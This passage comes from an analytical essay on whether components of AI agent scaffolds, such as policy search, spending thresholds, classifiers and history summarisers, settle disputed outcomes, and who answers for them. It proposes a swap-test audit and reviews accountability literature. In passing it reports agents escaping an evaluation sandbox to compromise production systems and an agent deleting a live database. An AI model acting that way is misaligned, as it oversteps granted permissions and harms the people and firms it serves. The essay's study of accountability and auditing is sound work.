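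- Adaptation: the component, or the team that tunes it, would change it if its effects changed.

The criteria draw on research into causation and on the philosophy of technology, but they are not an established test, and each has weaknesses.

Even the word "decision" can mislead. *Moral zombies*, a paper on algorithms and moral agency, quotes the computer scientist Noel Sharkey's warning that some terms act as "linguistic Trojan horses", because they bring in human concepts that have no counterpart in the machine. Calling a search ranking normatively active means only that its design affects who gets what, not that the ranking has beliefs or duties.

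### Why a changed outcome is not enough

If the power supply in the refund shop's server fails during a run, the customer gets nothing. The power supply therefore passes the substitution test, even though it doesn't decide anything, and neither did the payment outage in the earlier example.

One fix is to allow only swaps between working parts that a competent integrator might have chosen. Replacing one working power supply with another changes nothing, but having a search return four passages instead of three can change who gets money. This stricter test is the one worth running, but it still flags choices that don't involve values. Rounding 79.995 euros up instead of down changes the outcome by a cent, for example, and nobody has a serious view about which is right.

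In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues call context construction, parsing, retries, summarising and stopping "harness decisions". This is fair if a decision is anything that can change a benchmark score, but that definition doesn't distinguish the retry rule from the spending threshold.

### Rules delegated to objects

In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, the French sociologist Bruno Latour (1992) measures how much an object does by imagining what people would have to do if it weren't there. Without the shop's 50-euro threshold, for example, someone would have to read every refund request and pick out the large ones. Latour's own example is a building in Paris with a door that visitors tend to leave open. The occupants could train every visitor, pay a porter, or fit an automatic door-closer. Latour calls handing over a task in this way delegation.

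A device also requires certain behaviour from its users, and Latour calls this requirement prescription. A door with a strong spring hits anyone who follows another person through too closely. A hydraulic closer shuts gently, but it takes its energy from the person pushing, so Latour's grandmother and little nephews could not get in unaided. Latour concludes that people delegate force to objects, and also "values, duties, and ethics". Software has prescriptions too. At the refund shop, customers have to use the word "complaint" to reach the better model, but nobody tells them this.

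Brey (2005), in *Artifacts as Social Agents*, objects that this vocabulary stretches the meaning of politics to cover any prescription. A heavy weight attached to a hotel's room keys gets guests to hand them in, and so does a manager who asks them to. Latour's terms describe both in the same way, so nobody can single out people as responsible, or as victims, without applying the same words to objects. *The Care of Our Hybrid Selves* makes the related objection that Latour's analysis equates the influence of technology with ethics, when people also expect ethics to be about that influence.

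The objection succeeds if substitution is the only test. *A metaphysical account of agency for technology governance* attributes to Latour the view that an agent is anything that makes some difference to a state of affairs, and a power supply fits that definition. Adding a test of contestability excludes most such components. Nobody argues for a door without hinges, so the hinges settle no dispute. People may disagree about the strength of the spring, because a strong one keeps the heat in and a weak one makes the door easier for the grandmother to open, and those who pay for heating may weigh these effects differently from those who visit.

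Brey also shows that the setting matters, using Langdon Winner's account of low bridges on Long Island. Buses could not pass under them, which kept many Black New Yorkers who relied on buses away from the parks beyond. The same bridges would exclude nobody in a place where everyone drives or the buses are lower. A 50-euro threshold hardly matters to a shop that sells socks, but it affects most customers of a shop that sells headphones. A supplier therefore can't certify a component as neutral for every deployer.

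### Disputes and mistakes

People often disagree because one of them has missed something. Two clerks at the simulated bank might disagree about the customer who withdrew from a loan a day late, but they would agree once they had counted the days. A disagreement counts as reasonable here if it remains after everyone has read the full file and corrected their mistakes. For example, the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's answers to difficult conversations often disagreed, and more information would probably not have settled every case.

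The integrator's intentions are a poor guide to whether a component's decision is contestable. In *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, Klenk (2020) ties an artefact's values to the actions it makes more likely in the circumstances. Some philosophers tie them instead to the artefact's function and its designers' intentions, but Klenk objects that this makes the values hard to know and leaves no room for them to change. Klenk's approach suits scaffolds better, because an integrator who picks a summariser to save money can unintentionally weaken a customer's spending limit.

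Finality depends on what later steps catch in practice. If the supervisor has time to investigate one refund in five, she can reverse at most about a fifth of the choices that reach her, and none of those that end in a refusal before she sees them. Customers can also appeal, but only those who suspect that something went wrong will. Finality is therefore a matter of degree, and a deployer can measure it as the share of changed outcomes that nobody corrects.

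### Would anyone change it?

The adaptation criterion comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. Choosing right gets it the cheese with probability

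$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and choosing left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, these two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left.

A thermostat is closer to a scaffold component. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, an installed thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count the thermostat alone as an agent, but they do count the thermostat together with the process that created it. The 50-euro threshold works the same way. If prices doubled, the number would stay at 50, but the shop's team would probably raise it.

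The criterion should depend on what the team would do if someone told them how the search affects refunds, just as the mouse adapts only if it learns that the cheese has moved. Otherwise, an integrator who never checks which customers lose refunds could claim that nobody chose how the search behaves. The criterion should also cover errors in both directions, because a team that would fix a search that leads to too many refunds, but not one that leads to too few, is tuning the search in the shop's favour.

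*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the method of Kenton and colleagues for depending on how the analyst draws the causal model. The same situation counts as containing an agent if the analyst represents certain mechanisms as separate variables, but not if the analyst leaves them out. The paper also calls the method theoretical rather than practical. Both criticisms also apply to scaffolds. Almost any manufactured thing meets the criterion once the analyst includes its makers, since even a power supply's manufacturer would redesign it if servers needed a different voltage. The criterion is informative only if the team would respond to the disputed outcome itself, such as who gets refunds.

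A team might also not care about the outcome. Its search would then fail the adaptation test but still settle disputes between customers and the shop. It seems wrong to exempt a component because its owners are indifferent, so a component should count as normatively active if it meets the tests of substitution, contestability and finality. The adaptation test shows whether anyone is steering the component, and towards what.

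### Four small components

Suppose a shopping scaffold picks at random between two equally good lamps. The draw could have gone the other way, and nothing later reverses the sale, but neither lamp's maker has a better claim to it, so people could not reasonably dispute the result. The policy of drawing at random is more open to dispute if the lamps are only nearly tied, because it treats the makers alike but gives some buyers a slightly worse lamp. A team that found its draw favoured one maker would presumably fix it. The policy can therefore be normatively active even though no individual draw is.

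A cap on the rounds of tool use also passes the substitution test. People can dispute how much a shop should spend on complicated cases, which are the ones a tight cap cuts off, even though nobody prefers a half-finished refund. The cap's decision is less final if the shop hands unfinished runs to staff than if it closes their tickets, because the team may then never hear about those runs.

A keyword search is harder to classify because it can make a mistake in one case and a value-laden decision in another. In the headphones case, the passage on faulty goods largely answers the question in the customer's favour, so leaving it out is closer to a mistake than to a choice between values. Suppose instead that the policy has a 30-day limit and a clause that lets staff make exceptions for loyal customers. Staff could reasonably disagree about whether to make one for a loyal customer who changes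 their mind on day 34. If the customer's words match only the passage on the limit, the search settles the matter, because nobody sees the clause on exceptions.

The safety threshold is the clearest of the four. As the worked example on biology requests showed, someone has to judge where to set it, because tests alone can't determine that. A user whose request crosses the threshold can't overrule the classifier, and the company that runs the classifier adjusts the threshold in response to complaints and attacks.

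### The earlier cases compared

In the table, "yes" under finality means little or nothing later corrected the outcome. "Not tested" under adaptation mostly marks experiments, where no team was running a live product.

| Component | Substitution | Contestability | Finality | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's default effort | Yes | Yes: speed or quality | Partly: users could switch back | Yes: Anthropic restored it |
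| Claude Code's caching bug | Yes | No: nobody defends it | For about two weeks | Yes, as a repair |
| Grok's political instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes: replies are public at once | Yes: xAI kept editing them |
| Summariser in Chen's tests | Yes | Rarely: the rule gives the answer | Yes, without an approval step | Not tested |
| Fable 5's biology classifier | Yes | Yes | Partly: users see a notice | Yes: August revision |
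| Fable 5's hidden safeguard | Probably | Yes | Yes: users could not see it | Yes: reversed within two days |
| ChatGPT's emotional router | Yes | Yes | Mostly: users could not turn it off | Yes: new model in October |
| Reviewer at the simulated bank | Yes | No: the manual gives the answer | Yes: blocked actions don't run | Not tested |
| Order of equally good lamps | Yes | Yes, between their makers | Yes: no buyer has cause to complain | Not tested |
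| Critic on stereotype questions | Yes | Yes: false or missed accusations | Yes | Not tested |

The two Claude Code rows show why contestability matters. Both changes made the product's work worse in the same spring, and users could hardly tell them apart. But the effort setting favoured users who wanted faster answers over those who wanted better ones, while the caching bug benefited no one.

The summariser is harder to classify than its row suggests. In Chen's tests, the choice of summariser changed how often the agents broke a rule, but the rules were clear, so each violation was an error. Under a tight word limit, however, leaving out a rule can be a value-laden decision. If a summary has room for only one more sentence, which could state either the finance team's spending limit or the legal team's rule on outside email, the summariser's prompt determines which team's rule is kept.

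The bank's reviewer fails on contestability because Huyut's manual gives a right answer for every case, as an experiment needs. A real bank's manual would leave gaps, and the same reviewer could then settle disputes. In the simulation, the value choices are in the manual itself, such as its convention for counting days.

### When several checks are involved

Substitution can miss causes as well as flag too many. Suppose three separate checks each block a legitimate refund. Removing any one of them changes nothing because the other two still block it, so a deployer who swaps one component at a time would wrongly conclude that none of the three is responsible.

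Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this problem by grading causes. They count the smallest number of other changes, $k$, that would be needed before the outcome depended on this cause alone. Its degree of responsibility is then

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

and something that isn't a cause scores zero. Their example is an election with 11 voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so $k = 0$ and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before one more vote mattered. So $k = 5$ and each voter scores 1/6.

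More generally, if an outcome needs $r$ votes and gets $b$, then $k = b - r$. If any one check can stop a refund, blocking it takes one vote, so $r = 1$. When all $n$ checks block it, $k = n - 1$ and each check scores $1/n$. If any one check can stop a payment, approving it takes all $n$ votes, so $r = n$. When a forbidden payment gets all $n$ approvals, $k = 0$ and each check scores 1.

| Three checks in a row | What would have changed the result | Score of each check |
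|---|---|---|
| All block a legitimate refund | All three approving | 1/3 |
| All approve a forbidden payment | Any one blocking | 1 |

Chockler and Halpern point out that low scores indicate a system that tolerates faults, since no single part is critical. A shop wants this for forbidden payments that all three checks block, because the third check would still stop the money if the other two failed. But adding checks also makes wrongful refusals harder to undo, because a customer with a good claim would need all three checks to change.

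The scores don't have to add up to 1. They add up to 11/6 for the voters in an 11–0 vote and to 6 for the winners of a 6–5 vote. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that the degree of responsibility "does not act like probability at all". A shop could not use the scores as shares to divide the cost of an 80 euro mistake between suppliers.

The scores also depend on what the checks have in common. Suppose all three checks read a saved note that leaves out the fault, and each would have approved the refund if the note had been complete. Correcting only the note changes the outcome, so the note scores 1. Each check now scores 1/2, because once the note is corrected, any one check that still blocks is enough to stop the refund. That score stays at 1/2 however many checks read the same bad note. The more useful repair is to the component that wrote the note.

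Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what someone believed before acting. In one example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, and only one rifle is loaded, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Likewise, an integrator who had no reason to expect that a setting would lose refunds could have a low degree of blame, even if the setting's degree of responsibility is 1. Both measures leave out intentions and the available alternatives, so they don't settle moral or legal liability.

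### An audit that a deployer could run

A deployer first needs to know which choices the model makes at all. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang and colleagues cite an earlier paper for the point that a score reflects the model only if the scaffold leaves the decisions to it. That paper is *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, the audit of ComtradeBench, in which Zhang and colleagues write the point as a condition:

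$$D_{\text{claimed}} \subseteq D_{\text{model}}$$

Let $D_{\text{claimed}}$ be the set of decisions that a benchmark's designers say it measures, and $D_{\text{model}}$ the set that the scaffold leaves to the model. If some decisions in $D_{\text{claimed}}$ are not in $D_{\text{model}}$, the designers can either return them to the model or describe the score as the performance of the whole system.

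A test of a model's judgement has to leave the decision to the model, but that alone isn't enough. In one version of ComtradeBench, the model's only real choice after a fault was whether to retry or skip. No model skipped in 120 runs, so the test revealed nothing about the models' judgement. Similarly, if a human supervisor has approved all of the last 500 refunds, you can't tell from the records whether she is deciding anything.

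The condition applies to products as well as benchmarks. A shop that tells customers "a person reviews every large refund" is making a claim about who decides. If the search and the reviewer have already filtered out half of the disputed cases, the claim is misleading even though the supervisor exists. The shop could test this and its other components in six steps.

1. **List the components.** Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, divide a scaffold into six interfaces, which work well as headings: turning raw results into observations, building the context, controlling the loop, carrying out actions, updating memory, and enforcing permissions and checks. Under each, the shop writes down the settings, who can change them and who supposedly makes the choice. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) recommends recording the model version, tool privileges, and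 retry and timeout policies too, without which nobody can repeat the test.

2. **Find disputed cases.** Five people, including someone who speaks for customers, separately decide 300 past requests with the full file in front of them. They then compare reasons. If a missed rule or a miscounted day explains a disagreement, the case goes into a separate pile for finding errors. Suppose that 60 real disputes remain.

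3. **Swap one component at a time.** The shop runs the 60 cases on a copy of the agent with simulated payments, five times each because the model's output varies, and takes the majority result. It then changes one setting to a plausible alternative and repeats the runs. Where several checks block the same request, it also removes them together.

4. **Follow the changed cases.** For each outcome that differs, someone traces whether a supervisor, a later check or an appeal would have corrected it. The shop can test this directly by planting a few known wrongful refusals among the supervisor's ordinary work.

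5. **Question the team.** Before seeing the results, the people who tune the component write down what they would change if it favoured the shop, and what they would change if it favoured customers. The change log then shows whether they have acted that way before.

6. **Record the result and name an owner.** Zhang and colleagues give each benchmark they audit a "validity card" that marks every item as a pass, a fail or not probed, and they never read "not probed" as a pass. A shop can keep a similar card for each component, with the name of a person who answers for it, and repeat the tests when the model, policy or scaffold changes.

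Suppose the agent grants 24 of the 60 disputed refunds when the search passes three passages and 36 when it passes four, with 14 customers gaining a refund and two losing one. If the setting made no difference, a split at least this uneven would appear about four times in a thousand. The shop should also compare individual cases, because the totals can stay the same while the decisions change. If eight customers had gained a refund and eight had lost one, the agent would still have granted 24, but not to the same people. To see how many cases change by chance, the shop should run the original setting twice. If 3 cases change between identical runs and 16 change after the switch to four passages, the setting matters even when the totals match.

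The swap is also informative only if the component does something in the cases tested. Wang and colleagues found that summarisation fired in just 2 to 5% of runs when ready-made scaffolds used the model's full context, so they set a tight context limit when they tested single components. A shop that tested its summariser only on short conversations would find no effect and might wrongly conclude that the summariser is harmless.

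This testing is manageable for a small number of components. The original setting needs 300 runs, plus another 300 to measure chance variation, and each swap adds 300 more. Testing one swap for each of twenty components therefore takes 6,600 runs, not counting tests of combinations. A team that can't do that many runs could start with the components whose effects are hardest to reverse, such as the ones that close tickets or send money.

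The result depends heavily on who is on the panel. Five managers from the same shop might agree on nearly every case, and the audit would find almost no disputes for a component to settle. This is why the customer's representative matters, and a panel for a shopping agent would also need someone to represent the sellers.

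## Are scaffolds unaccountable decision-makers?

An audit can tell a shop which of its components settle disputes, but not who answers for them. Some critics of agents hold that often nobody does. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, describe AI systems whose power to act has outrun the means of assigning responsibility and repairing harm, so that a failure is "everyone's and no one's". Applied to scaffolds, the worry becomes an argument with four premises:

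1. Some components settle outcomes that people could reasonably dispute.
2. Their influence grows without anyone authorising it.
3. The people affected can't see or contest it.
4. No identifiable person answers for it.

The conclusion is that scaffolds are unaccountable decision-makers. Each premise has precedents in older writing about computers and bureaucracy, but some premises are much stronger than others.

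### When officials stopped deciding

Dutch student grants show how software can come to settle disputes. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how officials once assessed each applicant personally and had great freedom, which some of them used badly. A girl could get a smaller grant than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education.

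Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided without them, and a person looked at a case only if the student objected.

Automation removed personal prejudices, but Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion remained and passed to the system's designers, who had to define vague legal terms before a program could apply them. For example, the designers coded one reading of the rules on travel expenses, which an administrative court rejected.

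The premise requires only that a component's design settles the outcome. It therefore holds even if, as a sceptic could reply, the designers, not the software, settled the question of travel expenses.

A better objection is that much of the evidence concerns mistakes. In Chen's compaction tests and Huyut's bank, a component that changed the result usually caused an error rather than settling a dispute. Clearer cases, such as Fable 5's biology classifier, show that the premise is true of some components, but not how common such components are in an ordinary product.

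### How influence builds up

Nobody proposed the final form of the student grant system at the start. Bovens and Zouridis call the change "insidious" because administrators and politicians approved new regulations and investments but never openly debated whether they wanted the result. Part of the pressure was technical, because the agency needed fixed categories of decision to print decisions from templates. Those categories required a standard assessment, which determined what information to collect.

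Scaffolds can gain influence in at least four ways. One is through defaults that nobody changes. A programmer writing a search library has to choose how many passages it returns, and may choose three because that worked in a demonstration. If the shop's integrator keeps that number, the programmer has in effect set a term of the shop's refund policy without ever having heard of the shop. Most Claude Code users also kept the medium effort setting that Anthropic had chosen.

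Checks also tend to accumulate. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) sensibly recommends building a scaffold up iteratively, from guides that steer the agent beforehand and sensors that give feedback afterwards. However, it is easier to add a check after an incident than to remove it later. Whoever removes it may be blamed if the incident recurs, while the refunds it wrongly blocks rarely cause problems for staff.

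Suppose each check wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate refunds, independently of the others. With $n$ checks, the share of legitimate refunds that the shop blocks is

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

which is 1% for one check, 9.6% for ten and 18.2% for twenty. A manager who approved all twenty would have accepted a cost of at most one percentage point each time, and might well have rejected a proposal to block nearly a fifth of good claims. (If the checks tend to make the same mistakes, the total is lower.)

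When many developers reuse a component, they all adopt its supplier's choices. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, observe that large companies design toolkits and pre-trained models for general use, while the people who adopt them have one particular use in mind. Perhaps neither has checked how the component behaves in that use. This could matter for LangMem, the ready-made memory component in Chen's tests, because agents using it often broke rules that they had kept in another setup.

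Automated tuning can change outcomes even when the team never looks at them. In a hypothetical example, the refund shop lets a program choose the number of policy passages to close as many tickets as possible without staff. Out of 1,000 requests, 100 concern faulty goods that cost over 50 euros and broke after day 30. With four passages, the agent proposes a refund in all 100 cases, and each goes to the supervisor. With three, it refuses all 100 without involving staff. If 750 of the other requests close automatically under either setting, the share closed without staff is 75% with four passages and 85% with three.

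The program therefore picks three. A person chose the target, but they were thinking about staff time and may never have considered faulty headphones. Adding customer complaints to the target would help only partly, because customers who don't know they have a claim are less likely to complain.

The main objection to the premise about growth is that people authorise these changes all the time. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) point out in *Automated Discretion* that a minister or senior manager in Dutch agencies still has to approve every new application. But their account of the agency that collects traffic fines shows that such approval may control little. A small group of software developers there proposes improvements to management. The group has no formal authority, but it steers much of the development because management mostly responds to its proposals. Aghion and Tirole described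 this division between formal and real authority.

The claim that scaffolds are unaccountable decision-makers is too strong. Somebody usually approves each step, but often nobody approves the combined result. An organisation could fix this by periodically reviewing all its components together, which takes much less work than reconstructing twenty separate approvals after something has gone wrong.

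### Will better models make scaffolds matter less?

If models improve fast enough, the influence of scaffolds might shrink on its own. In *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, McAteer (2026) argues that models keep learning in training to do the scaffold's work, and that engineers then delete the parts they no longer need. The ARC-AGI-3 results fit this view, since OpenAI's newer models did far better even with the standard scaffold.

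In *Agent harness engineering*, Shaket (2026) agrees that capabilities are moving into the model but argues that permissions, policy and sandboxing (confining an agent to a closed environment) must stay outside it. The article starts from an incident in July, when agents under evaluation escaped their sandbox and compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Red Hat, which published the article, sells infrastructure for such controls, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The reasoning is still sound, because a more capable agent can do more damage when it acts without its owner's permission.

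These two views are compatible because they concern different components. Retry rules and step-by-step planning instructions make up for a model's weaknesses, so they are likely to disappear as models improve. A spending threshold or a safety classifier reflects what somebody is willing to permit, and somebody will still have to choose that when models are more capable. Thresholds and classifiers are also more likely to settle disputes, so a scaffold could keep most of its influence over who gets what even after most of its code is gone.

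When a model does absorb a component, accountability can improve or worsen. A model that searched the refund policy itself, for as long as it needed, would probably find the passage on faulty goods, and the shop's setting of three would no longer matter. But if training on the shop's old tickets had taught the model to turn late customers away, an engineer would have no single setting to change.

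### Seeing a choice and contesting it

The economist Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sinks" for arrangements that leave people with nobody to complain to. Progressive Geographies' *Dan Davies, The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) reproduces a description of his book that defines them as systems that delegate decisions to a rule book or standard procedures, so that nobody can identify the source of a mistake. 250bpm's *Accountability Sinks* gives a household example. A couple who quarrel about the dishes agree to wash them in alternate weeks. When one falls ill, the dishes pile up, and the other feels no responsibility because it isn't their turn.

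Davies's book also gives a more exact condition, quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*. A sink has to stop feedback from the person affected "from affecting the operation of the system". By this standard, a system with a good complaints desk can still be a sink. If the customer with the headphones complains and an employee returns the 80 euros, the customer has successfully contested the refusal. But unless the employee also tells the team that tunes the search, the setting stays at three and the next customer is refused too.

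Some organisations make even the first complaint difficult. When the Dutch agency for traffic fines started work, its penalty notices left out its telephone number because its managers thought the public should not be able to approach it. Davies, in *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, notes that managers create some sinks, but not all, deliberately to protect themselves. The shop's search could easily be an accidental sink.

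However, people can sometimes see a component at work. Anthropic's apps notify users when a classifier has sent a request to Opus, and a dialog box told Claude Code users about the new effort setting. Bovens and Zouridis also propose that agencies publish their decision trees and forms, and that a hardship clause let people raise circumstances the program doesn't cover. Both remedies would carry over to scaffolds. How visible a scaffold's decisions are therefore depends on how firms choose to design it and what they choose to disclose.

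The notices mostly reach the person using the agent, but the agent's choices also affect others. Lamp makers aren't told how an agent chose, and a shop's customers may not be either. For people in that position, the premise is usually true.

### Does anybody answer for it?

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which she co-wrote, applies them to machine learning. All four can arise with scaffolds.

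The problem of many hands is that when many people contribute to a system, none of them is clearly to blame. In the refund case, one person wrote the search library, another set the threshold and a third chose the tuner's target. Each could truthfully say that the refusal also depended on the others.

The next barrier is the habit of treating bugs as unavoidable, like natural hazards. Cooper and colleagues add that companies have a new excuse with machine learning, because a statistical system will always make some errors. A company could describe a wrongly blocked virologist as an expected false positive, even though it chose the threshold that determined how many people would be wrongly blocked. What counts as unavoidable also changes as tools improve, because failing to use an inexpensive tool that can catch an error starts to look like negligence.

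People may also use the computer as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since a bullet is part of the cause but has no intentions. The fourth barrier is ownership without liability, where companies keep their rights over software but disclaim responsibility for the harm it does in their terms of service.

The most direct objection to calling scaffolds unaccountable is that companies have answered for them. Anthropic explained the changes to Claude Code, and xAI apologised for Grok. Complainants also don't have to work out first which of the many people involved caused the harm. A shop's customer, for example, can complain to the shop. Cooper and colleagues note that a forum may hold someone accountable for harm they did not directly cause, because of their position in an organisation or their ability to give an explanation.

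Medsker and Virmani also give a reason to doubt the accountability vacuum they describe. They write that when an agent deletes a company's live database, people had defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. None of these people controlled the whole process, but each controlled part of it and could be asked about that part.

There is nearly always a firm to name, so the general claim that "no identifiable person answers" is false. But the affected person often cannot make anyone explain the component. Anthropic and xAI gave their explanations after weeks or days of public anger, and they largely chose what to include. Accountability in Bovens's sense needs a forum that can ask questions and impose consequences, and a customer who has lost 80 euros attracts no journalists or senators to do this.

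Cooper and colleagues don't think this is inevitable. They attribute the barriers to how firms produce and sell software, and they call tracing harm through reused models "an addressable technical challenge".

### The case that scaffolds are easier to hold to account

There is a good argument that critics should worry more about the model's accountability than the scaffold's. An engineer can read a scaffold's code, find out who changed a line and when, log what each component did, and reverse a bad change the same day. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and no engineer can point to the one that makes the model agree with users too readily. Concern about accountability may therefore be a reason to make more of an agent's behaviour depend on the scaffold.

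Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, gives this view some support. Solozobov lists six things that a good record of an automated decision should contain:

- the context of the decision
- its logic
- its connections to other systems
- indicators of its quality
- any human override
- its timing

Systems that use only explicit rules provide five of the six by design. Systems that combine rules with machine learning provide them partially, those that use only machine learning provide very little, and agents provide none.

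The ordering is plausible, but the scores come from one researcher's analysis using his own scheme, not from tests on working systems. The score of zero for agents also looks too low. Claude Code's transcripts recorded every tool call, so Vanik could count the files the agent read before each edit.

The four advantages are real but limited. Code can become unreadable with age. Zouridis and colleagues studied the Dutch systems for child benefit and income tax. A computer made 77% of the child benefit decisions in 2014 and decided about 90% of the 11 million income tax returns each year. They found the decision rules in both systems "virtually untraceable", because programmers had added to the software for so long that even IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the code. Scaffolds are younger, but even a clear line of code may reveal little about its effects. Someone reading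 the shop's code would see the number three, but would have to run past requests through it to learn how it affects customers with faulty goods.

Solozobov distinguishes between having enough data to replay a decision and having enough to judge whether it was sound. If the shop logs only the three passages that the model received, an engineer can reproduce the refusal exactly but can't see that the rule on faulty goods ranked fourth. To let the engineer judge the refusal, the log also has to include the passages that the search left out.

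Changing a setting back doesn't undo its earlier effects. Anthropic could restore high effort for everyone, but users had already spent hours repairing bad code. In the Dutch systems, staff could not delete a retracted decision that the software had stored as a code, and could only attach a note saying that it was wrong.

Companies also give models version numbers and can go back to an old one, so versioning is less of an advantage for scaffolds than it seems. But people can also change one part of a scaffold while keeping the rest fixed. This makes swap tests possible and is the best reason to think scaffolds are easier to hold to account.

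### Closed products and several suppliers

In a closed product, these advantages belong mainly to the company that is accountable for the scaffold. Anthropic's engineers could read all of Claude Code's scaffold and still needed more than a week to find the caching bug. Users with thousands of transcripts could show that the agent's behaviour had changed but not why. The public knew about Fable 5's hidden safeguard because Anthropic had disclosed it.

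Outsiders can't inspect a closed model either, so for them scaffold and model differ less than the argument suggests. If a company also sells direct access to the model, as Anthropic does, developers can test a scaffold's effect by comparing the model's behavior with and without it. But developers can't make this comparison for a component that runs on the provider's servers and affects every route to the model.

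Agents assembled from several suppliers are a harder case. Wright's *Your Agent Is Not the Model* (2026) divides an agent into the harness, the service that runs the model, and the model. One company supplies all three for Claude's own apps. The coding tool Cursor, as Wright describes it, has its own harness but uses various providers for the rest. The harness can also come from an outside supplier. InfoQ's *The Agent Harness* (2026) describes a finance assistant built in two ways, with Amazon's managed harness and with self-managed software, and treats the division of operational ownership as one of the trade-offs.

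Suppose the refund shop rents its policy search from one firm and its model from another. On Tuesday the search firm changes its ranking, and the passage on faulty goods drops from third place to fourth. Refusals go up, but the shop's own version history shows no change. To rerun Monday's requests, the shop would need Monday's ranking, policy index and model, which the suppliers may not have kept or may refuse to share. Although each firm can read, log and reverse its own part, nobody can do so for the whole agent.

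Solozobov similarly concludes that evidence becomes fragmented where agents delegate work across commercial API boundaries. The shop can reduce the problem by requiring fixed versions and advance notice of changes, and by saving every search result itself. If it does none of this, its agent may be harder to hold to account than a single closed model, even though most of the agent's parts are ordinary code.

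### Does "decision-maker" fit a component?

Drawing on anthropology and sociology, Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that people ascribe agency to one another, and sometimes to machines, in particular social settings, and that doing so makes sense only alongside accountability. They reject the idea that agency is something a model has more or less of. Their paper adopts a scheme with two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise, blame and demands for reasons, and having rights and duties. Both can be spread across people and machines, as they are among a self-driving car, its passenger and its manufacturer.

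They write about models and products that companies sell as agents, but their scheme also works for a component. The shop's policy search controls which passages the model receives. But the integrator designed it for a purpose, and if anyone anticipated how customers would react, it was a person. The search can't give reasons when challenged, and it owes the customer nothing. Only the search, integrator and shop together have most of what the scheme requires.

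On this view, "unaccountable decision-maker" is almost a contradiction, because a thing that nobody could ever hold to account isn't fully an agent. The complaint makes more sense when made about people, who have let software settle disputes without making anyone answerable for the results. Wording it this way also makes it harder for a firm to blame its product. Timaite and Castelle warn of "agency washing", in which a corporation avoids liability by attributing actions to its AI.

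One difficulty with their theory is that if agency depends on what people ascribe, then enough people saying "the system decided" might make it true, which would benefit such a corporation. They would presumably answer that people must also treat the system as answerable. They doubt that anyone can usefully do this with current models, which don't keep learning after training and so don't improve when blamed.

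Avoiding the word "decision" altogether also causes problems, because a firm can dodge questions just as easily by calling something a technical setting. "The search settled this refund" is accurate, and people can still ask who set the search up. Blaming the search will not change its ranking, so the customer's complaint has to reach someone who can change the setting from three to four.

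## Who is responsible when a scaffold shapes the outcome

The person who could change the shop's setting might work for the shop, for the firm that built the agent or for one of that firm's suppliers. These are often separate companies. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), firms that sell agent services mostly get their models from outside providers. Legal writers and researchers disagree about which of these companies should be responsible when something goes wrong.

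### A contract sent outside the firm

Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to manage its contracts. An integrator built the scaffold, and a third company developed the model. One morning, a manager tells the agent never to email documents to anyone outside the firm. By the afternoon, the scaffold has compacted the history into a summary that leaves out the rule. A colleague who doesn't know about the rule asks the agent to send a draft contract to everyone who commented on it. One of the commenters is an outside consultant who also advises a timber company.

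The draft contains the confidential prices of a rival timber supplier. The timber company undercuts them, and the supplier loses 200,000 euros in profit. (It may also have a claim against the consultant, which this example leaves aside.)

| | What it knew | How it could have prevented the leak | What it gained | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture maker | The rule, but not that a summary could drop it | Holding outside emails for approval | Staff time | That the agent sent the email |
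| Integrator | That the scaffold summarises, but not this rule | Re-inserting rules after each summary | The price of the product | Everything, if it stored the summary |
| Model developer | That summaries lose information, but not how this scaffold uses them | Better training, with uncertain effect | Fees for use | Perhaps the model's inputs and outputs, if it kept them |
| Supplier | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing from the agent | Its own loss |

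The American judge Learned Hand gave a rule for comparing precautions in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden $B$ is smaller than the probability $P$ of the harm times the loss $L$:

$$B < PL$$

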